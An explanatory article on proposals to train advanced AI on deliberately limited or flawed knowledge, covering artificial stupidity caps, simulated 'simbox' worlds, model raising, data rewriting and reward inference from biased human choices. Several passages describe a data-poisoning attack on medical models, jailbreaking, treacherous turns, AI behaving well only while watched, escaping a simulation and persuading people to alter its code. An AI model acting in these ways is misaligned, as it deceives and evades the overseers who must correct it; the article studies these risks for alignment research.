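# Training superintelligent AI on deliberately limited or flawed knowledge: the proposals and the evidence on alignment

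## What does it mean to train an AI on limited or flawed knowledge?

Training an AI on limited or flawed knowledge means withholding some of what its developers could teach it, or letting some of what it learns be wrong. Most of the gaps and errors in today's systems are accidental, but some researchers have suggested introducing them deliberately when training a future superintelligence, an AI that greatly exceeds human ability in almost every domain. One hope is that an AI acquainted with human error would understand people better. Another is that an AI with less knowledge or computing power would be easier to keep safe. Both hopes concern alignment, which means making an AI's aims and behavior match what people intend.

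Nobody has built a superintelligence, so nobody has run this experiment on one. The evidence comes from today's language models (often small ones), studies of people, and argument. Even developers' own safety plans tend not to cover superintelligence. For example, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025) describes how Google DeepMind plans to prevent severe harm from advanced AI, but leaves the novel risks of superintelligence to future work.

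### How a language model acquires knowledge

A language model is a neural network, which is made of many connected processing units. The strengths of the connections, called weights, determine how the model continues a given text. A training algorithm feeds in text, measures how badly the network predicts what comes next, and adjusts the weights to improve its predictions slightly. Facts end up in the weights because they help with prediction, without anyone entering them directly.

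The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment by more than 100 independent experts, divides AI development into stages. Developers first collect and curate a huge body of text, removing duplicates, harmful content and sometimes passages that contain dangerous knowledge. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model learns to predict this text, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then shapes the model's behaviour through methods that include fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen dataset, and reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others. Finally, developers build the model into a product, where it may also draw on web searches, databases of recent facts, or documents that a user pastes in.

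Developers can withhold or alter knowledge at any of these points, but the model may still learn the correct information at a later one. For example, a model that never read about a poison in pretraining can read about it in a search result.

*Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) describes how models store frequent facts strongly and rare ones weakly, and how some biomedical terms appear so rarely in ordinary text that a model barely represents them, if at all. So every model already has gaps that nobody chose. Models also don't learn each fact at a single moment. In the experiments in *LMEnt* (2025), a model learned and forgot facts throughout pretraining, and it learned the largest share of them near the end.

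A model may also recognise a correct answer that it can't produce, so it isn't always clear whether it "knows" a fact. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, fine-tuned eight open models on 150 invented facts, such as that Hoibalbali cures a disease named Blue Striped Axzazari. The models could judge whether a proposed answer was right before they could produce the answer themselves. When training moved on to unrelated material, their ability to produce the answers collapsed, while their ability to recognise them faded more slowly. The researchers then rewrote every training sentence to give a new answer, without saying that the old one was wrong. The models switched to the new answer, but when asked whether the old one was correct, they still accepted it too.

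The models were small and learned made-up facts in fine-tuning, so the result may not hold for facts that appear thousands of times in a large model's training data. It still gives reason to doubt that a model has no trace of a fact it cannot state, or that teaching it a new answer removes the old one.

### Four interventions

People often conflate four different things when they talk about limited or flawed knowledge. Suppose a company is building an assistant for hospital doctors.

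Developers might remove every document about a certain poison from an AI assistant's training data. This is left-out knowledge, meaning information that developers deliberately keep out of training. They usually do this by data filtering, in which an automatic classifier finds the chosen material and the developers delete it. The assistant then cannot tell a murderer how to prepare the poison. It also cannot help a doctor whose patient has swallowed some, because toxicology is dual-use knowledge, which has both legitimate and harmful uses.

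The company might instead train the assistant on documents that give the wrong dose of a heart drug. A false statement that developers deliberately train a model to assert or believe is called a taught falsehood. It can be harder to notice than a gap in knowledge, because the model may give a fluent, specific, wrong answer instead of no answer or a clumsy guess. A small amount of text may be enough to cause such errors. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) replaced 0.001% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) in a popular training dataset with medical misinformation. The resulting models were more likely to repeat medical errors, yet they scored as well as clean models on the standard medical benchmarks. The team was simulating an attack by a hostile outsider, but a well-meaning developer who planted falsehoods would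 have the same trouble checking where they had spread.

A third possibility is to leave the medicine correct and add recorded human error: real data on people's mistakes, which a model can use to predict or recognise them. Such data exist. Alanazi, Tully and Lewis (2019), in *Prescribing errors by junior doctors*, analysed 47 interviews in which doctors described 108 of their own prescribing errors. The researchers sorted the causes into types, and some errors fell under more than one:

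- mistakes from habit or a misapplied rule, such as prescribing the regular dose without allowing for a patient's poor kidney function (40)
- mistakes from not knowing something, such as that digoxin, a heart drug, needs a larger first dose (27)
- slips, such as writing milligrams for micrograms (19)
- lapses, such as forgetting to check for a penicillin allergy (19)
- failures of communication (7)
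- conscious rule-breaking (6)

The doctors chose which errors to discuss, so these figures are not true frequencies. Still, plain lack of knowledge accounts for under a quarter of the causes. An assistant with gaps in its pharmacology would err in only one of the ways these doctors did. Records like these add true information about people, provided the errors are marked. An AI trained on the same prescriptions without the corrections would learn wrong doses.

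Last, the company could leave the data unchanged and impose a capacity limit, which restricts the system's memory, speed or computation. *Artificial Stupidity* (Trazzi and Yampolskiy, 2020) suggests caps on working memory, storage and processing speed. An assistant with very little working memory might have read all of medicine and still forget an allergy listed on page one of a patient's notes by the time it reached page three. An extreme storage limit is similar to leaving out knowledge, since a system with tiny storage cannot hold many facts.

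### What human fallibility covers

Ignorance and false belief are the simple cases because information can correct them, whereas other failings remain even when someone is fully informed. For example, a doctor might not know that digoxin needs a larger first dose, or might sincerely believe that it doesn't, and a colleague could correct either in a sentence.

Systematic bias is one of them. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, object to the common practice of modelling human error as random noise scattered around good choices. People tend to go wrong in particular directions, and one can write some of those directions down. Grether's model, one of several that Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, borrow from economics and psychology, adds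 two exponents to Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence. With two possibilities it comes to:

new odds = (strength of evidence)^β × (prior odds)^α

Setting both exponents to 1 gives Bayes' rule. An α below 1 gives base-rate neglect, which means giving too little weight to how common something is. Suppose one patient in a hundred has a disease, and a positive test is nine times as likely in those who have it. Under Bayes' rule, a patient who tests positive has about an 8% chance of being ill. With α at 0.5, the estimate rises to about 47%. A doctor who reasons this way has all the relevant figures but will still overestimate the risk of every rare disease.

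Weakness of will is free, intentional action against one's own better judgment, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* (2008) describes it. Plato's Socrates denied that it ever happens. The twentieth-century moral philosopher R. M. Hare came close to agreeing, holding that when people are able to choose, their actions infallibly reveal what they think they ought to do. If Hare were right, an AI could infer people's values directly from their behaviour. Evans and colleagues describe a person who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets each cigarette. A model that inferred values this way could predict the person's smoking very well and still misidentify what the person values.

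Economists and psychologists often describe temptation with hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward d days away counts for 1/(1 + d) of its face value. Someone who discounts this way takes $100 today over $110 tomorrow, because tomorrow's $110 feels like $55. Offered $100 in 30 days or $110 in 31, the same person prefers the $110, because it feels like about $3.44 and the $100 feels like about $3.23, but they switch to preferring the $100 when day 30 arrives.

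The remaining form is bounded computation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, the economist Herbert Simon wanted to replace the perfectly rational agent of economic theory with one whose behaviour fits the information and computing capacity that real organisms have. Some departures from perfect rationality then look sensible. The statistician L. J. Savage gave the example of a bet on a remote digit of π. Under the theory of rational choice, the bettor must work out the digit, even if the calculation costs more than the prize.

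Griffiths (2020), in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, argues that limits of time, computation and communication shape human thought as a whole. People get less than a million hours of experience, so they must learn from few examples. GPT-3, a 2020 language model, was trained on text that would take over 5,000 years to speak aloud. People also have only one brain of fixed capacity, so they break problems into parts. A computer can solve any Rubik's cube in 20 moves or fewer by consulting a huge table, while the fastest human methods need around 50 moves but fit in a booklet. And people cannot copy the contents of one brain into another, so they depend on language, teaching and institutions.

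Griffiths traces human error and human efficiency to the same source. A thinker with limited resources does best to choose the line of thought c that maximises the expected value of the resulting action minus cost(c), which measures the resources the thinking uses. Shortcuts that do well by this measure will sometimes give wrong answers.

If Griffiths is right, deleting documents or planting a wrong dose in the training data gives a machine some human errors without the pressures that make human shortcuts worthwhile, so it does not make the machine think like a person. A capacity limit comes closer, but a slow machine with a small memory can still pass everything it has learned to a copy of itself, which no person can do. Griffiths explains why human minds work the way they do, but he does not test whether a machine under the same limits would be safer.

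### Understanding error and sharing it

Understanding a human error is separate from being prone to it. An assistant that never confuses milligrams with micrograms can still flag a prescription that says milligrams where the doctor surely meant micrograms. Another assistant might constantly confuse the two units and still be useless at spotting the same mistake in a doctor's writing.

Experiments by Cheng and colleagues show that large language models could imitate a human bias on request without having it as their default. The researchers took criminal trials from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, and had models play the court, revising their estimate of the defendant's guilt as evidence arrived over three rounds. With no instructions about how to reason, the large models stayed moderately close to Bayes' rule. When the prompt described a biased way of updating, they could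 approximate that instead. But the researchers supplied the equations, so the models were following a description of human error and did not have to discover it themselves.

Proposals to train AI on deliberately limited or flawed knowledge rest on two hopes, that the AI will understand our errors and that it will be too limited to be dangerous. Trazzi and Yampolskiy express both in one short article, but evidence for one is not evidence for the other. If records of prescribing errors helped a model predict doctors' behaviour, that would not show that people could control the model. If anything, predicting people well would give it one more way to manipulate them. Likewise, a model's inability to name a poison does not show how well it understands doctors. The two hopes may even conflict, because understanding human limits seems to take a fair amount of capability. In the courtroom experiments,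 which covered one task and a handful of models, small models often struggled to simulate biased reasoners and needed extra training to improve.

### Misuse and misalignment

"Dangerous" can also refer to different kinds of harm. Shah and colleagues call it misuse when a user intentionally gets an AI to cause harm against the developer's wishes, and misalignment when the AI knowingly causes harm that the developer did not intend. They use "knowingly" very broadly, to include learned instincts. Harm that the AI causes without knowing it belongs to a separate category, mistakes.

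Leaving a poison out of the hospital assistant's knowledge defends against misuse, because a poisoner who asks about it gets nothing useful. The gap does not change the assistant's aims, although if those aims were bad, the assistant would have one less weapon. Shah and colleagues likewise list removing dangerous capabilities among their measures against misuse, and look to better oversight and training to produce an aligned model. Teaching the assistant a wrong dose mostly creates a new risk of mistakes. One of their remedies for mistakes is to make AI more capable, which is hard to reconcile with any plan to make it less capable.

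Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, because an AI aligned with human goals can still serve people whose goals are terrible. They think alignment methods without this drawback are possible in principle.

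## What have people proposed, and what is each proposal meant to achieve?

Most proposals for deliberately limiting an AI address misalignment rather than misuse, but they differ in what they would limit and for how long. Some researchers would permanently cap an AI's memory and speed. Others would keep AIs ignorant of the real world only during testing, or would leave the facts in the training text but rewrite it to teach good values too. Still others think limiting what an AI understands about people is a mistake, because developers need the AI's understanding to align it.

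### Artificial stupidity

*Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (Trazzi and Yampolskiy, 2018) proposes making AI safer by deliberately making it worse at some things. Programmers have long done this for other reasons, and the paper collects cases like the following. Video-game designers give enemy soldiers bad aim, and have them miss with the first shot so that the player notices where the attack is coming from. Google's Duplex, a 2018 system for making appointments by phone, said "uh" to sound more natural. A chatbot named Eugene Goostman convinced 33% of the judges in a contest that it was human, partly by posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy whose weak English excused its mistakes.

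Their proposal is for artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can handle the full range of intellectual tasks that people can. They want to hold it at or below the ability of an average person. They argue that AI tends to surpass human level soon after reaching it, as Go programs did within months, and that people could lose control of a superintelligence. They aim to prevent superintelligence and offer no method for aligning one. They concede that nobody could build a safe superintelligence from their design.

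Trazzi and Yampolskiy set the caps by estimating the limits of the brain. It stores between 10^10 and 10^15 bits and performs at most about 10^17 operations per second. People hold around seven items in working memory and take up to a tenth of a second to process a complex image. The AGI's short-term memory would hold only two or three pointers to items in a long-term store. The AGI would also pause before each decision, and for longer when more options were likely, as people do.

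Trazzi and Yampolskiy propose much less long-term storage than the brain has. In 1950 the computing pioneer Alan Turing proposed a test in which a machine tries to pass for human in a text conversation, and thought 10^7 bits, a little over a megabyte, might be enough for a version of it. Trazzi and Yampolskiy consider anything above about 10 gigabytes unsafe because the compressed text of English Wikipedia takes up about 12 gigabytes. They reason that a system holding that text would have all human knowledge at hand and so be superintelligent in the quality of its thinking.

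This argument is weak, and not only because 12 gigabytes do not fit into 10. Having Wikipedia on a phone doesn't make a student superintelligent, and an AI with an internet connection doesn't need to store Wikipedia at all. The cap is also a poor measure of danger. A language model with 3 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up about 6 gigabytes and would fit under the cap, while the strongest open models have hundreds of billions of weights and would exceed it whether or not they are dangerous.

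Trazzi and Yampolskiy see a similar problem with speed. The brain evolved for particular tasks but isn't necessarily efficient at them, so an AGI might outperform it with fewer operations per second. They conclude that developers would have to specify the AGI's internal structure too. They also cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who describes three kinds of superintelligence, based on speed, quality of thought, and many smaller minds working together. Caps on a single machine do little to prevent the third kind if the machine's owner can run a million copies.

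Hardware caps also fail if the AGI can rewrite its own code or buy computing power online. Trazzi and Yampolskiy suggest hard-coding a ban on self-modification, or encrypting the source code. They argue that an AGI of at most human intelligence would not be persuasive enough to talk a person into changing the code for it, though fraudsters of ordinary intelligence persuade people to hand over their savings.

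The most unusual part of the proposal is a list of 14 human biases to build into the AGI. One is the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long a task will take, which is supposed to stop the AGI from successfully planning a takeover. But people with this bias still make plans. They finish late and over budget, and they may be more willing to start because the job looks easy. An AGI with this bias might attempt a takeover that a better-calibrated one would reject as hopeless, and even a failed attempt could do a lot of damage.

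Another is confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence for what one already believes. Trazzi and Yampolskiy expect it to make the AGI keep confirming that it is useful to help humans. That only works if the AGI starts out with the right belief. If training left it with a slightly wrong idea of what people want, the same bias would make that idea harder to correct.

The spotlight effect makes people overestimate how closely others are watching them. An AGI with this bias would behave much the same with or without supervision. This is the most promising of the three biases because it addresses what Bostrom calls a treacherous turn, in which an AI behaves well while it is weak and turns on people once it is strong enough. But the bias would make the AGI cautious without improving its aims, and it would stop working if the AGI learned to tell when nobody was looking. It also fits badly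 with the paper's suggestion to keep the AGI from knowing that anyone is observing it.

The paper reports no experiments with any of these biases, and Trazzi and Yampolskiy warn that some could make the AGI behave irrationally. They assume that AGI will come from neural networks that emulate parts of the human brain. They admit that general intelligence may be impossible under such heavy constraints, and that a ban on self-modification may conflict with corrigibility, an AI's willingness to accept correction.

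Even describing the limits is hard. Trazzi and Yampolskiy call a problem AI-complete if humans can solve it and every other problem humans can solve converts efficiently into it. They count the Turing test as AI-complete because a judge can pose any such problem as a question. A full specification of human limits would include which questions a person can answer in a given time and which answers the person would probably give. An AI with that specification could pass the Turing test by giving those answers, so writing the specification is at least as hard as passing the test. If Trazzi and Yampolskiy are right, developers could not specify human limits completely until they could already build an AI of human ability, which is the AI the limits were meant for. They therefore settle for rough bounds.

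In their 2020 article, Trazzi and Yampolskiy ask researchers to pool measurements of human limits in one standard format, so that any AI developer can look up the relevant figure. The article leaves out the list of biases and puts more weight on understanding human limits than on sharing human errors. It also makes the much stronger claim that an AI cannot align with human values without a complete understanding of human cognition. They don't argue that the understanding must be complete, and people can respect each other's wishes without one. A shared collection of measurements could be useful even if the claim is false.

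Aliman, Kester and Yampolskiy (2020), in *Transdisciplinary AI Observatory*, contrast artificial stupidity with a rival view they call eternal creativity. Yampolskiy also helped propose artificial stupidity, so the paper is more a comparison than an attack. The rival view draws on the physicist David Deutsch, who thinks people are special because they can create new explanations. On this view, regulators should focus much more on whether an AI can consciously create and understand explanations than on how intelligent it is. Aliman and colleagues said no AI could do this at the time.

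If an AI could ever create new knowledge, memory caps would not make it predictable, because nobody can foresee knowledge before someone creates it. The AI would be as uncontrollable as a person and would deserve the same rights. Supporters of eternal creativity would therefore enhance the creativity of both people and machines. Deutsch holds that a superintelligence could surpass people only in speed and memory, and that technology could give people more of both.

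Both camps treat speed and memory as adjustable, though one would reduce the machine's while the other would increase people's. Their dispute about predictability depends on an idea of conscious explanation that is hard to test. One can doubt that human-level AI is safe without accepting Deutsch's philosophy, because people of ordinary ability have done enormous harm and a cap at human level would not stop an AI from doing the same.

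### Raising AIs in simulated worlds

An AI that knows it is being tested can behave well until the test is over. Jacob Cannell's essay *LOVE in a simbox is all you need* (2022) proposes to address this problem by raising AIs in simulated worlds, or "simboxes", where they would have little chance of discovering that they were in a simulation.

The agents would know nothing about computers. Cannell would replace technology with magic, so that developers could see how an agent handles a dangerous power without giving it a reason to think about simulations. In the simulated physics, minds would be separate from matter, and nobody inside could build a thinking machine. The agents also would not know that they had developers or that anyone could edit their goals. Their ignorance would make good behaviour more likely to be sincere. It would also make escape less likely, since an agent that has never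 heard of computers would not look for a security flaw in one.

LOVE stands for "Learning Other's Values or Empowerment". Cannell bases the training on an account of how people become altruistic, in which old parts of the brain supply a few instincts and the neocortex, which starts out mostly blank, develops values on top of them as it learns to model other people. An AI that grew up among other intelligent agents could learn to care about their goals in a similar way. Empowering people means increasing their influence over their own future. That influence is useful for almost any goal, so an AI that empowers people could help them without having a full list of their values.

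Developers would start a new agent in each simbox, see whether it helped the other agents or tried to dominate them, and adjust the design. Eventually they would use the same training method and design, including the built-in instincts, to train a final version for the real world. This version would learn about computers, science and human history, because an AI that knew nothing about them would be of little use.

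The biggest gap in the argument is that the tests would show how a design behaves when the agent knows nothing about computers or developers, while the released AI would know about both. To trust the results, one must assume that the agents' kindness came from their design and upbringing and did not depend on their ignorance. The assumption is needed even if the agents never see through the simulation, though a superintelligent one might.

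The results could also be hard to interpret. Cannell points out that a fully aligned agent might conquer its world to stop a worse agent from doing so, and he thinks the real test is what it does afterwards. An agent raised in something like human society might also learn to look kind rather than to be kind, as some people do. A simulated village might expose a psychopath, but it wouldn't show how an agent treats foreigners.

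Cannell thinks large populations of agents would need little extra hardware. He estimates that a single high-end graphics chip can do roughly as much computing as a human brain but has far too little memory, so the efficient solution is to train many agents in parallel that share most of their weights. But such agents may be unusually alike, and getting along with near-copies of themselves is weak evidence of goodwill towards humans. His case rests on argument and on analogy with the brain, so an experiment with even a small simbox would add a lot to the evidence.

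### Teaching values along with facts

Developers usually give a model most of its abilities in pretraining and its values in post-training. In *From Model Training to Model Raising*, Aydin, Cyron and colleagues (2025) object to this order, which they consider an accident of history. Early models were weak, so researchers concentrated on making them more capable, then added values to the existing process when the need became urgent. But by post-training, a model has already absorbed most of its patterns of reasoning, along with whatever values its training text contained. Aydin and colleagues compare adding values this late to putting lipstick on a pig. As evidence, they cite how easily users can trick leading models into breaking their rules, known as jailbreaking, and how ordinary fine-tuning can accidentally make a model misbehave.

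Aydin and colleagues would rewrite the pretraining text as the experience of a single "I". The model would get an account of someone sitting down to read *Moby Dick* rather than the bare text. A biography of a scientist who faked data would come with the reader's thoughts on how one lie required more lies. A kind grandfather might talk about stewardship while explaining forestry. The material would start with simple definitions of honesty and work up to dilemmas in journalism, medicine and law. Since all knowledge would reach the model through the same "I", they expect its skills and values to become hard to separate.

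They compare this to bringing up a child. An existing AI would teach the model by rewriting its training text, and would eventually pass on all its own knowledge and skills, so the model would not stay ignorant. The limits would apply to the framing and order of the facts.

Aydin and colleagues acknowledge several drawbacks. Developers would have to commit to a set of values at the start, and a model with firm values might be harder to adapt to different products. The teacher would also be one of today's models, with the same superficial alignment. They reply that the teacher would be safe in a closed setting, with no malicious user to provoke it. That addresses attacks on the teacher but not its own errors. If the teacher has a slightly wrong idea of kindness, the student will absorb it from millions of documents, and it will be hard to remove because the training is designed to make values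 hard to remove.

*Formal Raising* (Drechsler and Plump, 2026) traces the idea to Turing, who suggested building a child-like machine and educating it instead of programming an adult mind. Turing also noticed that the teacher might not understand what was happening inside the pupil. Drechsler and Plump find a similar gap in model raising, which does not explain how anyone could check the values a model has absorbed.

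One proposal is to write some values as explicit rules, ranked by priority, that a program can check. In one example, an attacker asks where someone is. A true answer would endanger a life, breaking a rule with priority 100, while a lie would break a rule with priority 50, so the program chooses the lie. But the program relies on a description of each action and cannot check whether that description is accurate. If the description classes a manipulative message as harmless, the program may approve the message.

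Three of the researchers behind model raising have since helped test part of it. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) took 500 billion tokens of ordinary training text and had a model write first-person comments on about a tenth of the documents. These documents included every one that a classifier rated as harmful and a similar amount of harmless text. The comments averaged 53 tokens and followed a written statement of values, called a constitution. The researchers then trained several 3-billion-weight models. Some were trained on the comments throughout pretraining, one only in the last stage, and others not at all. All the models then received the same post-training.

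The models that saw comments from the beginning followed the constitution best. They ranked truthfulness and justice highest among 16 values, while the others put learning and creativity first. They also chose the risky option less often in moral dilemmas that the training had not covered. Their advantage there over models that saw comments only later was about 4 percentage points for a smaller model trained on 100 billion tokens and 19 points for the larger one. Late comments worked at least as well for resisting jailbreaks.

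These experiments support the claim that early values go deeper, but they cover only part of the proposal. Minder and colleagues left the documents in their original form and order, so they did not test the lived experiences, the family conversations or the graded lessons. They scored the dilemmas by which of two written options the model assigned a higher probability, and a model that assigns the right answer a higher probability may still act differently over a long task. They also tested only two model sizes, which is too few to establish a trend. The benefits shrank when post-training did not match the character established by the comments.

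First-person training text may also teach a model beliefs that the writers didn't intend. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026), researchers trained models on immediate reactions that all expressed one core belief about the self. Psychologists' examples of such beliefs include being worthless or incapable. The researchers then tested the models on 96 situations written by clinicians and found that the belief had spread beyond the training reactions. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to instil values through first-person text, but a model trained on text whose narrator keeps apologising might also acquire an unintended belief about itself.

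The online essay *Making alignment a law of the universe* gives a different reason for rewriting the data. Some abilities help with almost any goal, so an AI that is bad at multiplication has a reason to improve. But the essay argues that an AI so powerful that people cannot affect its plans has no similar reason to become better aligned, so small errors in its aims will not correct themselves.

Which abilities are useful to a language model depends on its environment, which during pretraining is text. If much of the internet described a technology for reversing gravity, a model trained on that text would learn to use the technology when designing rockets. Post-training could discourage such designs, but the author expects it would only suppress the idea, which might return when the model was confused or faced conflicting demands. Lying and scheming are common throughout human writing, so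 the author expects models to learn them as options in the same way.

One essay proposes changing the training text until scheming is as useless to a model as denying gravity. It borrows an experiment from Antonio Clarke, in which an existing model rates documents against a set of principles and rewrites the bad ones. Researchers would train one model on the original text and another on the revised text, then compare their alignment and general ability. Clarke put the cost of revising the 500 billion tokens in GPT-3's dataset at about $187,500, though the author thinks prices are about twice as high as Clarke assumed. The essay reports no results, but if the experiment worked, a model could try revising the training data for its own successor.

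Clarke's method uses a stronger model to clean the data for a weaker one, so Clarke acknowledges that it can't keep working at the frontier, where no stronger model exists. A reader asked whether aligning an agent's environment is any easier than aligning the agent, and Clarke agreed that it isn't, at least for alignment that has to last. An AI that acts in the world keeps learning from it, and can learn that scheming sometimes works.

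If the editors make every schemer fail, they also teach the model that scheming never works, which is false. A model trained on such text might be bad at spotting fraud and worse at understanding why people commit it. This would undermine the hope that an AI will understand human failings. Minder and colleagues avoid the problem by leaving the documents intact and putting the values in the comments.

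### Using everything the AI understands

In a public debate on AI risk, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell discussed a story in which an AGI is told to fix climate change and decides to eliminate humans because they emit carbon. She called this the fallacy of dumb superintelligence, the assumption that a machine could be smarter than people in every respect and still not understand why they made the request.

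*The (partial) fallacy of dumb superintelligence*, another online essay, partly agrees with her. A very capable AI would probably understand what people meant, but it might not care, because its goals are separate from its knowledge. The author thinks developers can still use that understanding. They could train an AI until it has a good concept of, say, human flourishing, pause training before it becomes superhuman, and make that concept its goal.

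Many safety researchers used to rule this out because they expected an AI to improve suddenly and unpredictably once it began to learn. Developers would then have had to specify its goals before it understood anything. But neural networks have learned at a fairly predictable pace, at least below human level, so the author thinks developers will have time to pause.

The essay describes three ways to connect goals to what a model has learned. In one, which is already widely used, people judge a model's answers and further training rewards the kind they prefer. A limited number of judgments has a large effect because they only need to pick out well-formed concepts the model already has. The author doubts that this method is enough on its own. Another way is to give an agent built on a language model its goals in plain English and rely on its grasp of what the words mean.

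Steve Byrnes has the most detailed plan, which is for a brain-like AI with a separate component, called a critic, that rates how good each thought or outcome is. Developers would get the AI to think about human flourishing, record which units in its network became active, and set the critic's weights so that it rated that pattern highly. The AI would then pursue whatever its concept of flourishing included.

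On this view, gaps in the AI's knowledge of people are harmful. An AI that had never read about grief or regret would have a poorer concept of flourishing, and developers would be pointing its goals at that poorer concept. The plan also puts knowledge first and values later, the reverse of the order that Aydin and colleagues recommend. The results from Minder and colleagues favour introducing values early, but are not conclusive. Their models were small and may have had only a crude grasp of human values. The experiments also compared early comments with late ones and did not test connecting goals to a concept.

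Even this plan relies on limiting the AI, because developers must pause while it is still weak enough to control. The author accepts that the resulting alignment would be loose, and that later learning or self-modification might change it. Someone would also have to choose the right goal. If the attempt failed, developers would have an AI with a very good understanding of people and a different goal from the one intended.

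One reader suggested limiting the AI's goals instead of its knowledge, and pointed to computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's proposal for an "AI scientist" that would understand the world and answer questions honestly but have no goals of its own. People could ask it about the hidden consequences of another AI's plans. The author thought this would probably work, but doubted that the whole world would agree not to build AIs that pursue goals. Another option is to let an AI know all the facts but leave it uncertain about what people want, so that it has a reason to defer to them.

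Few of these proposals have gone through any experiment:

| Proposal | What it limits | Intended benefit | Tests so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial stupidity (Trazzi and Yampolskiy) | Memory, speed, storage and self-modification, with human biases added | An AGI that stays at or below human ability | None in the paper |
| Simboxes (Cannell) | Knowledge of computers and the real world, during testing only | Sincere behaviour in tests of altruism, and less risk of escape | None of the full scheme |
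| Model raising (Aydin and colleagues) | The framing and order of training text | Values that are hard to separate from skills | Early first-person comments, in models of up to 3 billion weights (Minder and colleagues) |
| *Making alignment a law of the universe* | Text that makes scheming useful to a model | Alignment that corrects itself | None in the essay |
| *The (partial) fallacy of dumb superintelligence* | Ability, during a pause in training, but not knowledge | Goals based on the AI's own understanding of people | Training on human feedback is in wide use, but Byrnes's plan is still a sketch |

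## Can an AI work out what people want without knowing how they go wrong?

Most of the proposals above need an AI that has a good idea of what people want. Nobody can write all of that down, so researchers would like AI to learn some of it through reward inference, which means working out what a person values from what they do. This is difficult because behaviour reflects both what people want and the mistakes they make in trying to get it.

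### From choices to preferences

Developers could train an AI to copy people rather than infer what they want, but it would also copy their mistakes and have little to guide it in situations nobody has faced. An AI that knows the goal behind people's behaviour can look for better ways to reach it.

Economists also try to infer what people want from what they do. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes how economics and AI separately developed nearly the same mathematics for this. One team of economists studied car ownership in Denmark, where taxes on new cars have long been very high. They estimated what drivers wanted and used that to predict the effect of tax rates with no close precedent there. The largest published engineering application that Rawat and Rust know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to learn how travellers weigh traffic,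 distance, hills, safety and scenery. It improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%.

Reward inference needs a model of how people choose. The usual one assumes that people tend to pick the better option but slip at random:

probability of an action ∝ exp(β × value of the action)

Here β (beta) measures how reliably the person picks the best option. If one option is worth 2 more than the only alternative, the person picks it 50% of the time when β is 0, 55% when β is 0.1, 88% when β is 1 and 99.8% when β is 3. To infer preferences from behaviour, the observer uses the formula to calculate how likely the behaviour would be under each possible set of preferences, then applies Bayes' rule.

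Suppose a person on the way to a salad bar passes a doughnut shop and buys a doughnut. Before the purchase, the observer thinks the person is equally likely to prefer doughnuts or salad. In this invented example, the preferred food is worth 2, the other is worth 0, and β is 1. A doughnut lover would buy the doughnut 88% of the time and a salad lover 12% of the time, so after one purchase the observer is 88% sure that the person prefers doughnuts.

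Now suppose that passing the shop adds a temptation of 3 to the doughnut. This affects the choice but not how much the person values the food. A doughnut lover buys a doughnut 99% of the time. A salad lover also buys one 73% of the time, because the doughnut now scores 3 against the salad's 2. An observer who knows about the temptation and sees someone buy a doughnut is only about 58% sure that the buyer prefers doughnuts.

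Watching for longer does not help an observer who ignores the temptation. Over 100 days, a salad lover would buy about 73 doughnuts and 27 salads, and the observer would become practically certain of the wrong answer. Estimating β from the data would not help either, because the observer would conclude that the person was a somewhat unreliable doughnut lover. An observer who knows about the temptation would become practically certain of the right answer from the same 100 lunches. A doughnut lover would hardly ever walk past that shop, so each salad multiplies the odds that the person prefers salad by 40, while each doughnut divides them by less than 1.4.

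Developers use the same formula to train chatbots. People compare pairs of answers, and a separate model learns scores that make their choices likely. Horter, Markham and colleagues point out in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) that developers normally keep β fixed, which treats every judgement as equally reliable. If the judges all share a bias, the scores will reflect it. According to *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), the standard method also assumes that one judgement per pair is enough, because asking other judges or rewording the question would reveal the same values.

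Rawat and Rust explain that economists often interpret the randomness differently, assuming that the person knows things the researcher can't see. A sensible choice can therefore look random. The doughnut buyer, for example, may have skipped breakfast. The formula is the same whether an odd choice was a mistake or had a good hidden reason, but an AI has to tell these apart to help the person.

### Writing the errors into the model

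Evans and colleagues, who object to treating human error as random noise, built a model that includes some specific errors. They kept the noisy-choice formula and added false beliefs, so that a person might walk to a noodle shop without knowing that it had closed. They also added hyperbolic discounting, which makes people change their minds as a reward gets close. The model includes "Naive" people, who expect to stick to their plans, and "Sophisticated" people, who foresee that they will change their minds and plan around it.

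The setting was a small map with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a doughnut store. Alice takes the shortest route to the café but goes into a doughnut store on the way. If she had wanted a doughnut all along, she could have gone to the nearer branch. The program infers that either her choices are very noisy or she is Naive. If she is Naive, she must value the café more than the doughnuts, though not by enough to resist them when they are close by. Beth takes a longer route to the café that avoids the doughnut store, which suggests that she is Sophisticated. But if the noodle shop is closed, she may have been heading there without knowing it was closed, then settled for the café.

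In another test, one person made three trips, two ending at the doughnut store and one at the café. A model that did not account for temptation inferred that the person preferred doughnuts and treated the café trip as noise. Evans and colleagues' program assigned a 59% probability to a preference for the café, because the café trip included the same detour as Beth's. Of 50 people who saw the same trips, 54% chose the café.

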